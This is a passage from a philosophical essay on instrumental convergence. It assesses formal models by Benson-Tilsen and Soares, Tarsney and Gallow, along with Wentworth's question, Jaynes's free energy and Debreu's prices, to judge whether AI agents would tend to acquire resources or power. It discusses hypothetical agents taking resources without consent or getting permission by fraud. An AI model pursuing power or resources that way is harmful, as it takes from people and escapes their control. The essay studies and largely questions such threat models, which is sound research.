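The model also separates means from ends. Utility depends only on the regions' final states, not on the agent's resource pool or the path taken to reach them. The transition functions T_i don't depend on the pool either, so a region's state can't automatically record what the agent holds.

The model excludes an agent that wants to own as little as possible. Suppose such an agent has two units of energy. It can halt immediately and keep both, or use them to flip a bit and flip it back. The regions end in the same states either way, so the model assigns both plans the same utility, but the agent would prefer the plan that leaves it with no energy. The model also excludes an agent that wants energy for its own sake.

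A modeller can sometimes get around this by adding records to the regions. In the Bit Universe, the energy the agent holds is its initial energy plus the number of bits burned minus the number of flips. If each region includes a count of its own burns and flips, a dislike of energy proportional to the amount held can be written as a sum over regions.

An upper limit on how much energy the agent should hold can't be written as a sum of separate utilities for each region. Suppose the agent starts with no energy, and each of two regions has one bit that it can burn for one unit of energy. Its utility is 1 if it holds at most one unit and 0 if it holds two. If utility were a sum over regions, the utilities of burning neither bit and burning both would add up to the same total as the utilities of burning only the first and burning only the second. But the first pair adds up to 1 and the second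 pair to 2.

Still, a preference for holding little would not necessarily protect anyone's resources. In the earlier two-region example, the agent burned all four bits of h to fill region a with 1s. It could burn one bit at each step and use the energy at the next, which would still use up all of h, though the agent would never hold more than one unit and would finish with none.

A concern about taking things would protect h. The model can represent a simple version of this concern, because each burned bit leaves an X behind and the utility function for h can subtract something for every X. An agent that would take things only with permission is harder to represent.

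Suppose the state of h includes whether its inhabitants have given permission. The agent can ask and then burn a bit, or burn the bit and then ask. If the inhabitants agree either way, h ends in the same state, so the model can't rank asking first above burning first. The modeller can fix this by adding a "taken without permission" state, which h enters if the agent burns a bit before they agree.

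This fix fails if the owners live in another region, g, because the transition function for h does not depend on the state of g. Adding up utilities across regions doesn't help either. Suppose the agent gives utility 1 to taking the bit with permission, −10 to taking it without permission, and 0 to leaving it alone. If utility were a sum over regions, taking with permission plus leaving the bit alone without permission would have the same total as taking without permission plus leaving it alone with permission, but the totals are 1 and −10.

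Region g could instead yield a token that represents permission. The modeller would need separate actions for burning a bit with and without the token, and h would have to record which one the agent used. The permission is then a resource like any other, and an agent that is indifferent to g would be as willing to get it by fraud as by asking honestly. To rule out fraud, the state of g must record how the agent got permission, and if the agent used something from a third region to persuade the owners, that may need a record too. The modeller has to think of each of these distinctions and add it.

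Fungibility makes the same problem harder to see, because money is the same whether it is earned or stolen. Thorstad would not rob a bank but hopes to be paid every month. Kock mentions a strict version of the individual-token view that labels each token with the complete history of how it arose, which would distinguish wages from stolen money. But these labels would not affect utility in the multi-region model, and a modeller who treats pools as the same when they allow the same future actions would remove the labels.

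### Does the model assume its conclusion?

A critic could therefore say that Benson-Tilsen and Soares get their result by leaving out the agents that would contradict it. They write that resources are never detrimental, but they exclude every agent for whom owning resources, or having taken them, is bad in itself.

A comparison with Tarsney strengthens this charge. His framework also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but this is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. He can therefore say that his assumption is only about how agents pursue their goals, whereas excluding the pool and the path is an assumption about what the goals are. Tarsney mentions that an AI system could in principle have an intrinsic aversion to power as a final goal, though intelligence alone would not guarantee it. A modeller could represent this aversion in his framework by including the agent's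 power in the description of each outcome.

The best defence of keeping the resource pool out of the utility function is that nobody can model a means without separating it from the ends. If utility depended on the pool, an agent might gather tokens just because it liked having them, and we would learn nothing about instrumental convergence from its behaviour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make explicit what the utility and transition functions depend on, so readers can check whether a particular agent fits the model.

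The exclusion helps ensure that spare tokens do no harm, but Theorem 2 also needs a region that yields tokens and somewhere else to use them. A modeller can also relax the exclusion by adding a term to the agent's utility that depends on what the agent holds and how it got it. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest values of this term. By the same argument as for Theorem 3, an agent that is otherwise indifferent to region i must still take a non-null action there if the better plan for the other regions is worth more than u + δ. A slight dislike of owning or taking things therefore doesn't overturn the result when the gain is large.

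This defence answers the charge of circularity, but it leaves the theorems with a narrower scope than Benson-Tilsen and Soares sometimes claim. If an agent cares a lot about permission, δ is large and the extended theorem implies nothing about what the agent will do. The theorems can't establish that such agents are rare. Thorstad argued in 2024 that anyone who thinks superintelligent agents will lack moral motivation has to give an argument for that view, and the form of a utility function doesn't provide one.

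Benson-Tilsen and Soares end their paper by asking whether we can design a highly capable machine that pursues a simple goal, such as curing cancer, without any incentive to amass resources. One proposal is to make the machine averse to amassing resources, or to taking them without consent. The utility functions in their model can't express this aversion in general, so the theorems are not evidence that the proposal would fail, or that anyone knows how to build such a machine.

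## Defining a resource by the options it adds

A modeller can define a resource solely by what it lets an agent do, without listing resource tokens. Tarsney's framework makes this possible, although his subject is power. He represents a situation as a decision tree, where the agent chooses the path at some branching points and chance determines it at others, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each of its choices, and the agent may decide by tossing a coin.

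A tree and a strategy together determine a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. Each position in the tree has a set of lotteries that the agent could get by following some strategy from there. The agent values a lottery by its expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. It values a position by the expected utility of the best lottery available from it.

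Under this definition, a resource is anything that enlarges the set of available lotteries. Waste heat that has no effect adds no lotteries, so it is not a resource. Two units of energy are fungible if exchanging one for the other leaves the set unchanged. The modeller no longer has to list tokens but must still list outcomes.

### Inclusion

Suppose an agent without a train ticket has to stay in town A, while an agent with a ticket can stay in A or go to B or C. Tarsney counts the position with the ticket as more powerful because it includes every lottery available without the ticket and adds some new ones. Spare tokens in the multi-region model work the same way.

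Survival and information fit this pattern too, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have without it.

Proposition 1 states that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position with the larger set. A random agent's utility function comes from a distribution that meets the two earlier conditions, on swapped utilities and on sets with positive volume, and that gives zero probability to utility functions that value every outcome equally. If two positions are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

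The larger set is never worse, because it contains the best lottery in the smaller set. To show that it is sometimes better, take a lottery that only the larger set contains. Because the agent can randomise between strategies, the smaller set contains every mixture of its members, which makes it convex. A flat surface can therefore separate it from the extra lottery, so some utility function gives the extra lottery a higher expected utility than the best lottery in the smaller set. If the difference is δ, changing each outcome's utility by less than δ/2 does not reverse the preference. The utility functions that favour the larger set therefore fill a positive volume and have a positive probability.

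In the ticket example, suppose the utilities of A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. For 2/3 of goals, B or C is best and the agent wants the ticket. For the other 1/3, A is best, so the agent is indifferent and takes the ticket half the time. The overall probability that it takes the ticket is therefore 5/6.

Splitting outcomes changes this probability but can't lower it to 1/2. If A is split into ten ways to spend an evening in A, all available with or without the ticket, the probability falls to 7/12. If B is split into ten instead, it rises to 23/24. The counting theorems could reverse because a modeller could split an end state that only one of the choices led to. Here, every outcome available without the ticket is also available with it, so splitting one of those outcomes adds options to both positions.

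### Interiority

The agent with the ticket gains nothing if it likes A best. Tarsney's second relation, interiority, excludes such cases. It requires every lottery in the smaller set to lie in the interior of the larger set, so the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction.

For example, suppose a space probe without fuel will drift to one of three moons, A, B or C, with equal probability. With fuel, the agent can send it to whichever moon it likes. The possible lotteries over the moons form a triangle, where each corner represents reaching one moon with certainty. The agent can reach any point in the triangle with fuel, but only the centre without it.

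By Proposition 2, a random agent will, with probability 1, choose the position with the larger set. The agent's best lottery in the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger set, so the agent could move a little probability from any outcome to any other and still have an available lottery. Unless the agent values all outcomes equally, it can improve the lottery by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one. In the probe example, fuel raises the agent's expected utility from the average of the three utilities to the highest of them.

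Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power can increase an agent's power in this sense because they help with whatever goals it sets for itself. He admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". One reason is that a lottery in the interior gives every outcome some chance of happening. If an agent can already rule out an outcome, for example by deleting the only copy of a file, no resource can extend its options in that direction. In the multi-region model, nothing happens by chance, so the agent can always guarantee some final state. Interiority therefore never ranks one position above another in that model, and only inclusion applies.

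Tarsney concedes that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that either relation can rank, because each action usually closes off something that another leaves open. He compares the results to theorems about free information or infinitely repeated games, which are informative even though such information and games don't exist.

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its value a tautology. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively at no cost, it is bound to be useful. But free birthday candles are useful too, and nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will collect them. Thorstad similarly finds it unsurprising that an agent would want to be better placed to achieve its goals. Tarsney replies that his propositions are elementary but still informative, because they cover survival, information and resources, and because an agent that strictly prefers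 a more powerful position will accept some risk to reach it. Suppose an attempt to refuel the probe might strand it at the agent's least favourite moon. An agent that values only one moon will accept any risk below 2/3, while one equally happy with two will accept any risk below 1/3. This is a good defence of the propositions, but whether real money or energy expands an agent's options in the required way is a factual question.

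Defining resources by options also leaves out scarcity. In the multi-region model, a token can be in only one region at a time, but one agent can gain options without anyone else losing them. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would each go along with any other suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. He thinks power must be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it to others to work out when gaining power means disempowering someone else.

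### Splitting an outcome the agent cannot control

Now suppose a probe sent to moon C is equally likely to land in the north or the south, and the agent can't change those odds even with fuel. If the modeller lists the two landings separately, there are four outcomes, and the possible lotteries form a solid pyramid instead of a flat triangle. The agent with fuel can still reach only a flat triangle inside the pyramid, because it must give the two halves of C equal probabilities. A flat triangle has no interior in three dimensions, so Proposition 2 no longer applies, although the probe and the fuel are the same as before.

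Inclusion still holds after this split, because the modeller has divided the probability of C in the same ratio in both positions. Using the relative interior, which ignores directions in which the larger set does not extend, restores interiority. For example, the centre of a triangle is in the triangle's relative interior even when the triangle lies inside a pyramid. An example in the appendix to Tarsney's paper already requires the relative interior, since it treats an even chance of two outcomes as interior to a choice between them.

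The proof needs a small change. Let l be the agent's best lottery in the smaller set, and suppose the larger set contains a lottery m with a different expected utility. If m is better than l, the agent prefers the larger set. If m is worse, moving slightly from l in the direction away from m gives a lottery better than l, which is still in the larger set because l is in its relative interior. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two sets only if every lottery in the larger set has the same expected utility.

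With four outcomes, this can happen even if the agent does not value them all equally. If an agent assigns a utility of 1/2 to both A and B, 1 to the north of C and 0 to the south of C, its expected utility is 1/2 wherever it sends the probe, so it has no use for fuel. The set of such utility functions has zero volume, but Tarsney's conditions do not rule them out. Suppose that half the time the four utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and half the time they are 1, 0, 1/2 and 1/2 in a random order. This distribution meets all three conditions, but the agent has a 1/12 chance of being indifferent and therefore a 1/24 chance of declining the fuel.

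Proposition 2 holds for the relative interior if the larger set contains at least two lotteries and the distribution gives zero probability to any set of utility functions with zero volume. Independent uniform draws satisfy the second condition. The conclusion also holds if both halves of C have the same utility, since the agent is then indifferent only if it values all three moons equally. The modeller can therefore divide C either way without changing the prediction.

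This depends on the fuel having no side effects. If a fuelled probe always lands in the south of C, the agent loses its chance of a northern landing, and both relations fail. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 0.5 to each of A and B, 1 to a northern landing and 0.2 to a southern one. Its expected utility is 0.5 with fuel and about 0.53 without, so it prefers to drift. A real resource almost always affects some details of the outcome, and the more details the modeller includes, the harder it is for either relation to hold.

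### When outcomes record the acquisition

One such detail is whether the agent acquired the resource. If the modeller lists "in A with a ticket" and "in A without a ticket" as separate outcomes, an agent with a ticket cannot bring about any outcome available to an agent without one. The two sets of lotteries do not overlap, so inclusion and interiority both fail, and using the relative interior does not change this. A full record of the agent's actions, like the student's blog, has the same effect.

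Gallow's grand-world descriptions include such records. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change its desires so that it will choose a. If it cares only about a and b, keeping its desires is never worse. If it may also care about which desires it has, it sometimes prefers to change them, but Gallow finds that it is still more likely to keep them. If all the utilities are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the probability that it keeps them is 2/3, because keeping them gives it the better of two draws, while changing them gives it a single third draw.

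The table gives the probability that the agent takes the train ticket, with the same kind of draws.

| How the modeller lists outcomes | Ticket not recorded | Ticket recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| Ten evenings in A, with or without a ticket | 7/12 | 6/11 |
| Ten evenings in A without a ticket, one with it | Not possible | 3/13 |

In the first two rows, recording the ticket lowers the probability but leaves it above 1/2. Tarsney defines a third relation that applies here, which requires only that the larger set include a relabelled copy of the smaller one, much as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. Relabelling "in A without a ticket" as "in A with a ticket" provides the copy. Tarsney proves that a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

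But relabelling brings back the individuation problem. Once the two positions have separate outcomes, the modeller can describe one in more detail than the other, as in the last row, and most goals then favour going without the ticket. The modeller might have a reason to list the evenings for one position only, because an agent that doesn't buy a ticket has time and money for other things.

The probe example changes in a similar way. If outcomes record whether the agent took the fuel, and all six utilities are independent uniform draws, the probability that it takes the fuel falls from 1 to 5/6. This assumption is extreme because it gives taking the fuel as much weight as the destination. If every agent instead values the moons as before but loses 0.1 utility from having fuel, about 11% decline it. If the loss is 0.01, about 0.1% do.

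Tarsney sets aside agents with preferences about their own actions. He accepts that no goal is certain to attract every agent if some might be arbitrarily averse to pursuing it. But he suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still favour power on balance. The first two rows of the table support this, but the last shows that it also depends on describing both positions in equal detail.

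His theorems allow any ranking of outcomes, so the assumption that agents ignore how they reached an outcome enters only when someone applies the theorems. The same outcome can be available with and without a resource only if the list of outcomes leaves out whether the agent acquired the resource and from whom. Leaving this out has the same effect as excluding the resource pool from utility in the multi-region model. An agent that objects to theft is compatible with Proposition 1, but the proposition then does not apply to its choice of whether to steal.

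### More energy or more money?

Even when outcomes are defined without reference to how the agent reached them, inclusion can't rank every pair of positions. Suppose extra energy would let an agent rule out any one of three outcomes, leaving equal chances of the other two. Extra money would instead let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Only energy can reduce a probability to zero, and only money can raise one above 1/2, so neither set of lotteries includes the other.

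Tarsney uses this three-outcome version of the earlier example of agents that are easy or hard to please to prove Proposition 5, that no complete ranking of positions works under every permitted distribution. His conditions forbid limiting a distribution to one kind of agent, because that excludes most utility functions. Mixing in a tiny chance of all the others meets the conditions and barely changes the agents' choices.

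Less extreme distributions can also give different results, even when neither favours any particular outcome. If the three utilities are independent uniform draws, 2/3 of goals favour the energy. If each utility is instead the cube of such a draw, which makes high utilities rarer, only about 43% do.

A numerical measure of power doesn't resolve this. Tarsney considers one that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability with which the agent could bring about an outcome in that set, and averages these probabilities. The energy scores 0.6875 and the money 0.65, so anyone using this measure would predict that most agents choose the energy. That prediction is wrong for the second distribution. Predicting the choice requires knowing something about how agents come to have their goals. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* argues more broadly that nobody can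 predict bad outcomes from AI without taking a position on how AI systems tend to select plans.

Inclusion can still compare different amounts of one resource if the larger amount has no drawbacks. It can also rank money above energy if the money would buy the energy with some left over, but that depends on what is for sale.

Tarsney thinks his results will be most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The results would be less useful in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive options such as a quiet private life.

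He adds that absolute power is arguably impossible if one divides outcomes finely enough. The agent with fuel has absolute power over which moon the probe reaches, but not over where on moon C it lands. If the agent assigns utility 1 to a northern landing on C and 0 to every other outcome, fuel raises its expected utility from 1/6 to only 1/2.

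## Can resources be identified from physics or from prices?

If a resource is whatever adds options, someone still has to list the options. A more ambitious approach would identify resources from the world itself. In 2022, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what program could find all the resources in a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics.

Wentworth's interest came from coherence theorems, which show that an agent that never wastes resources must act as if it has a utility function. In the simplest case, a person will pay $1 to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, $1 to swap mushroom for anchovy, and $1 to swap anchovy for pepperoni. After three swaps, the person has the original pizza and $3 less. One reader of Wentworth's post thought that circular preferences were a fault even if they lost the person no money. Another asked why a cycle that costs nothing would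 be a problem.

Wentworth sides with the second view and calls money a "measuring stick of utility". Without such a measuring stick, the theorems are empty, because even a rock maximises some utility function, such as one that rewards staying put. Wentworth hoped for a definition of resources that starts from physics and doesn't assume agents, so that it could help identify which physical systems contain them.

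### More is better, and amounts add

The relevant properties of money are that more of it is better, other things equal, and that amounts add up across decisions, so two payments of $1 total $2. Some readers disputed the need for additivity. One argued that the agent only needs to be able to exchange the resource for things it cares about and never prefer to have less of the resource. Another took Wentworth to mean that utility must rise in proportion to the resource, and pointed out that most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer.

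Dollars can add up even if their utilities do not, so the point about richer people is no objection. The pizza example does not require addition. If each swap leaves the person with less of something they would rather have more of, three swaps leave them with the same pizza and less of that thing, however one measures it. Addition matters when one compares separate decisions. Suppose a firm pays $10 to save a kilogram of steel in one factory but refuses to pay $5 to save a kilogram in another. If it reversed both decisions, it would save the same amount of steel and have $5 left over. Showing this requires comparing dollars spent in one factory with dollars spent in the other. The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares involve no such comparison, so they do not require additivity.

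Another reader noted that a resource an enemy controls makes an agent worse off. The program would therefore have to work out who controls each resource as well as where it is.

### A circle

Wentworth thinks energy or money is a sensible measuring stick to the extent that one accepts instrumental convergence, since both help with a very wide variety of goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason in the opposite direction, from resources to the conclusion that agents will gather them, so relying on both arguments is circular.

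Some definitions of instrumental convergence make the circularity worse. Thorstad quotes several in his June 2026 paper. Adam Bales and colleagues define instrumental convergence as the claim that certain subgoals, including acquiring resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. If "resource" just means something useful for a wide variety of goals, that part of the claim is true by definition. Leonard Dung defines it only as the claim that some goals are useful in this way, without mentioning resources.

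Dung's version could be false. A world could have a hundred locked rooms, each containing what a different kind of agent wants, and a hundred keys that each open a different room. No key would help more than one kind of agent, so that world would have no convergent means. Our world seems different, but a definition can't establish that. To avoid circularity, one has to identify resources without asking how many goals they serve, and then find out how many they serve.

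### Energy that can do work

Omohundro names the same four physical resources as Bostrom: space, time, matter and free energy.

A program might begin by looking for a quantity whose total never changes. This would find energy, but energy is not always useful. A bath of water at room temperature contains a great deal of it, yet nobody can run an engine on the difference between the bath and the room, because there is none. Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as lifting a weight. In surroundings at a constant temperature T, it is

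F = U − TS

where U is the system's energy and S is its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer measures and controls. The fall in F is the most work that anyone can get from a change at that temperature.

For example, suppose a mole of argon (about 40 grams) at 300 kelvin (27 °C) slowly pushes a piston until the gas has doubled in volume. If it behaves as an ideal gas, it does about 1,730 joules of work. Its energy stays the same because heat flows in from the room, but its free energy falls by the same amount as the work done.

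Free energy depends on which differences an agent can act on. Jaynes (1992), in *The Gibbs Paradox*, explains this with an observation the physicist J. Willard Gibbs made in the 1870s. Removing the barrier between equal amounts of two different gases at the same temperature and pressure lets them mix and raises the entropy by nR log 2, where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant. The increase is the same however similar the two gases are, but there is no increase if they are the same gas.

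Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which differ only in that A2 can pass through an element called Whifnium. Chemists who have not yet discovered Whifnium would notice nothing when A1 and A2 mix, and they would be right to assign no entropy to the mixing, since they have no way to get work from it.

After the discovery, they can build a piston that lets A2 through but not A1. A1 then pushes the piston as it expands into the whole container. With one mole of each gas at 300 kelvin, this gives 1,730 joules of work. Jaynes adds a second imaginary element, Whafnium, which lets only A1 through. With one piston of each element, the chemists get about 3,460 joules, enough to lift 35 kilograms by ten metres. This is exactly the temperature times the entropy of mixing. Without the pistons, the gases may mix exactly as they could have before the discovery, down to the path of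 each atom, but the chemists now know they are wasting 3,460 joules.

The two-piston experiment would seem to violate the second law of thermodynamics to anyone who had never heard of Whifnium. Heat from the room would have turned entirely into work, with no apparent change in the argon. In such a case, Jaynes advises looking for a variable that somebody is controlling and the observer has overlooked.

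A better-informed observer might know that A2 also consists of two kinds, and Jaynes says that this could go on forever. Subdividing a gas this way resembles splitting one end state into a million, except that a new distinction yields work only if the agent has a way to use it. Adding 1,000 labels to a description of ordinary argon therefore yields no work. If two moles of gas really contained 1,000 kinds in equal amounts, each in its own thousandth of the container, mixing them could yield about 34,500 joules, ten times as much as mixing two kinds, but the agent would need a suitable piston for every kind.

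### Is free energy subjective?

Others share Jaynes's view. In *Yet another resolution of the Gibbs paradox*, Tseng and Caticha (2001) say that a system has many entropies, and that whether to treat particles as distinguishable depends on the resolution of the experiment. Physics World's *Quantum mechanics gives new insights into the Gibbs paradox* explains that an informed observer can extract work where an ignorant one can't, because the work depends on the observer's apparatus. *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026) interprets entropy as a measure of ignorance instead of disorder, and uses this to relate information to the work available from mixing.

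According to Jaynes, some people reject any close link between entropy and information because it would make entropy subjective. He replies that the number of fish you can catch is an objective fact, even though it depends on how much you know about fish. This is a good reply because once we specify an agent's knowledge and equipment, the amount of work it can extract is fixed, and an experimenter can measure it.

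Wentworth's program would therefore need as input what the agent can measure and control, as well as the physics. Without limits on measurement and control, it would identify resources almost everywhere. An agent that knew the position and velocity of every molecule in the bath, and could act on each one, could in principle use the water as fuel. The rules of the Bit Universe specify in advance that the agent can't get energy from an X, but an agent with finer instruments might find some order there.

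Whether matter is a resource also depends on the available technology. Uranium ore was useless as fuel until people discovered nuclear fission. Bostrom's assumption of mature technology is therefore essential, because it sets the agent's abilities close to the limits of physics. Without it, the list of resources would vary with the agent and the century.

Free energy avoids the circularity because its definition refers to what an agent can do, not to what it wants. Tarsney requires the same of any notion of power that is meant to predict behaviour when nobody knows the agent's goals. There is also a physical reason to expect free energy to be widely useful. At a constant temperature, compressing a gas, separating a mixture or charging a battery uses up at least as much free energy as the result contains. But an agent that wants things to cool down and mix can just wait. How many goals require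 free energy, and how much they require, are open empirical questions whose answers don't depend on how "resource" is defined.

### Resources relative to free operations

*A mathematical theory of resources*, by Bob Coecke, Tobias Fritz and Robert Spekkens, extends this dependence on ability beyond heat and gases. In many of the theories it covers, one first chooses the operations that an agent can perform freely, as often as it likes and in any combination. Anything the agent can't produce with these operations is a resource.

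In one theory of this type, anything in equilibrium with surroundings at a given temperature is free. A bucket of water at 20 °C is then worthless in a room at 20 °C, but it could drive a small engine in a room at 2 °C. In another theory, two physicists in separate laboratories can do anything they like with their own equipment and can telephone each other, but they can't send each other quantum systems. Entangled particles are a resource for them because they can't create the particles' correlations by these means. They can use up entanglement to transfer a quantum state from one laboratory to the other. If they could send quantum systems for free, they could make as much entanglement as they wanted, and it would no longer be a resource.

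Geometry provides an example of a resource that involves no physics. For someone who can use only a compass and a straightedge, a drawing of a circle and a square with equal areas is valuable. They cannot construct it from a blank page, but if they are given it, they can use it to draw many other figures.

A mathematician can choose the free operations in many ways, but Coecke and colleagues say that most choices may have no physical interest. A choice is physically interesting only if the free operations are exactly those that some real set of constraints allows the agent to perform without limit. The choice also determines what counts as a resource. In one quantum theory, the free operations are all reversible operations, discarding systems, and preparing completely random states. If preparing any one other kind of state is also free, the agent can approximate every possible operation,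 so nothing counts as a resource.

Their framework is also relevant to Wentworth's two properties. One reader of the post wanted to separate resources that people use up, such as fuel, from tools such as screwdrivers. Coecke and colleagues include both, and use the term "catalyst" for a resource that must be present but is not used up. They also show that amounts do not always add. Quantum states that break a symmetry, for example by picking out a direction, are a resource for an agent with no other way to tell directions apart. By one standard measure, the value of N copies grows only as the logarithm of N, so going from 1,000 copies to 2,000 adds about as much value as going from a million to two million.

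For Coecke and colleagues, the basic question is which resources an agent can turn into which others, and a numerical measure is a cruder summary of the answer. If the agent can't turn either of two resources into the other, the first may have a higher value on one measure and a lower value on another. A program that reported a single number for each resource would hide the fact that their order depends on the measure.

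Recent formal proposals also take the agent's abilities as an input. Tarsney (2025) starts from the lotteries available to an agent. Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) start from the policies feasible for it, holding its objective, history and model of its environment fixed. They add that expanding the set of policies does not guarantee that a trained system will use the new ones effectively. Neither paper explains how to work out an agent's options from physics alone.

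One of Wentworth's readers made a more physical suggestion, that an agent's resources are structures that amplify its actions into large and distant effects. For instance, a person can press a key and have a bushel of apples shipped across the planet. The reader admitted having no idea how to turn this into a method. The suggestion also assumes that someone has already identified the agent and its actions.

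### What prices settle

Physics does not provide a common scale for a tonne of steel and an hour of someone's labour, but a market does. Debreu (1983), in *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, his Nobel lecture, describes how the theory of markets begins. The theorist lists all the commodities in the economy and chooses a unit for each. A bundle of goods is then a list of quantities, z, and a list of prices, p, gives it a single value:

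p · z = p_1 z_1 + p_2 z_2 + … + p_l z_l

where l is the number of commodities. If steel costs $700 a tonne and electricity $60 a megawatt-hour, three tonnes of steel and ten megawatt-hours are worth $2,700. At fixed prices, these values add up, because two bundles together are worth the sum of their separate values. More is also better in the sense that a richer agent can buy everything a poorer one can, and other things too.

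But the number of dollars means little by itself. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, points out that multiplying all prices and consumers' wealth by the same number doesn't change how consumers behave. A program that only counted money would measure a thousandfold increase in a country's wealth if the country added three zeros to every price, wage and banknote.

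In this theory, prices are in equilibrium when people want to buy exactly as much of each commodity as there is. Suppose an island has ten barrels of fuel and ten barrels of water. If every islander spends half of their wealth on each, a barrel of fuel trades for a barrel of water. If they all spend three quarters of their wealth on fuel and the rest on water, it trades for three barrels of water. If they spend only a quarter on fuel, it trades for a third of a barrel. The price of fuel changes with how the islanders spend their wealth, even though the fuel burns equally well in all three cases.

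Prices depend on what people want, so unlike free energy, they can't identify resources independently of preferences. Debreu's account of trade in large economies even assumes that every consumer prefers a bundle with more of every commodity, so one can't use it to prove that agents will want more goods. Other versions of price theory allow zero or negative prices, but they no longer assume that more of every commodity is better.

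Prices are still useful evidence. People with very different aims pay for electricity, which suggests that it serves many purposes. But prices reflect what human buyers want, and they give more weight to buyers with more to spend. A machine might have no use for wheat except to sell it. Prices can also miss things that are very useful. The sunlight that falls on a roof has no separate price, but an agent with solar panels could do a lot with it.

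### What prices presuppose

Before anything can have a price, someone has to decide what counts as the same commodity. Debreu's *Theory of Value* (1959) defines a commodity as a good or service with specified physical characteristics, to be delivered at a specified date and location if a specified event occurs. Debreu credits the inclusion of events to the economist Kenneth Arrow. A litre of water in London today is a different commodity from a litre in the Sahara today, or from a litre in London next June if there is a drought. The book treats labour the same way, so a truck driver's work is a well-defined commodity once its time and place are specified. With ten goods, five places, twelve months and four kinds of weather, there are 2,400 commodities.

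Dividing commodities too finely does little harm, although the choice of list seems to raise the individuation problem again. Suppose the list separates fuel in red cans from fuel in blue cans, and nobody cares about the colour. If both are on sale, they must have the same price, since everyone would otherwise buy the cheaper one, so every bundle is worth the same as before. A list that is too coarse causes more trouble, because no single price for water could be right in both London and the Sahara. The distinctions that matter are those that affect what people will pay for a commodity or what it costs to supply, and these are facts about the market.

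Real markets offer only some of these commodities. Few people can buy a contract for a litre of water to be delivered next June only if there is a drought. If something has no market, it has no market price to indicate how useful it is, so an economist has to estimate its value in some other way.

Modeling money takes more than a list of commodities. In the simplest version of Debreu's model, nobody holds money, and a price is only the rate at which one commodity exchanges for another. He mentions money among the extensions that other economists have made. Money is useful because other people will accept it, so a castaway alone on an island could use banknotes to light a fire but not to buy food.

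Where people accept money, almost anything they will buy can become a means to other ends. An agent with no interest in art can still use a $100 million painting by selling it to buy computers. If no one would buy the painting, the agent would have little use for it beyond the canvas, but a charged battery would still run a motor. An agent that could take the computers by force might not need the painting even if it could sell it.

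The value of money depends on what other people own, want and will accept. An agent can't change these facts by describing the market differently, so the value of money is no more arbitrary than the free energy of argon. But in a simulation with unfamiliar physics, a program would have to find the traders before it could find their money. Wentworth wanted to use resources to find the agents, so a definition based on prices would be circular.
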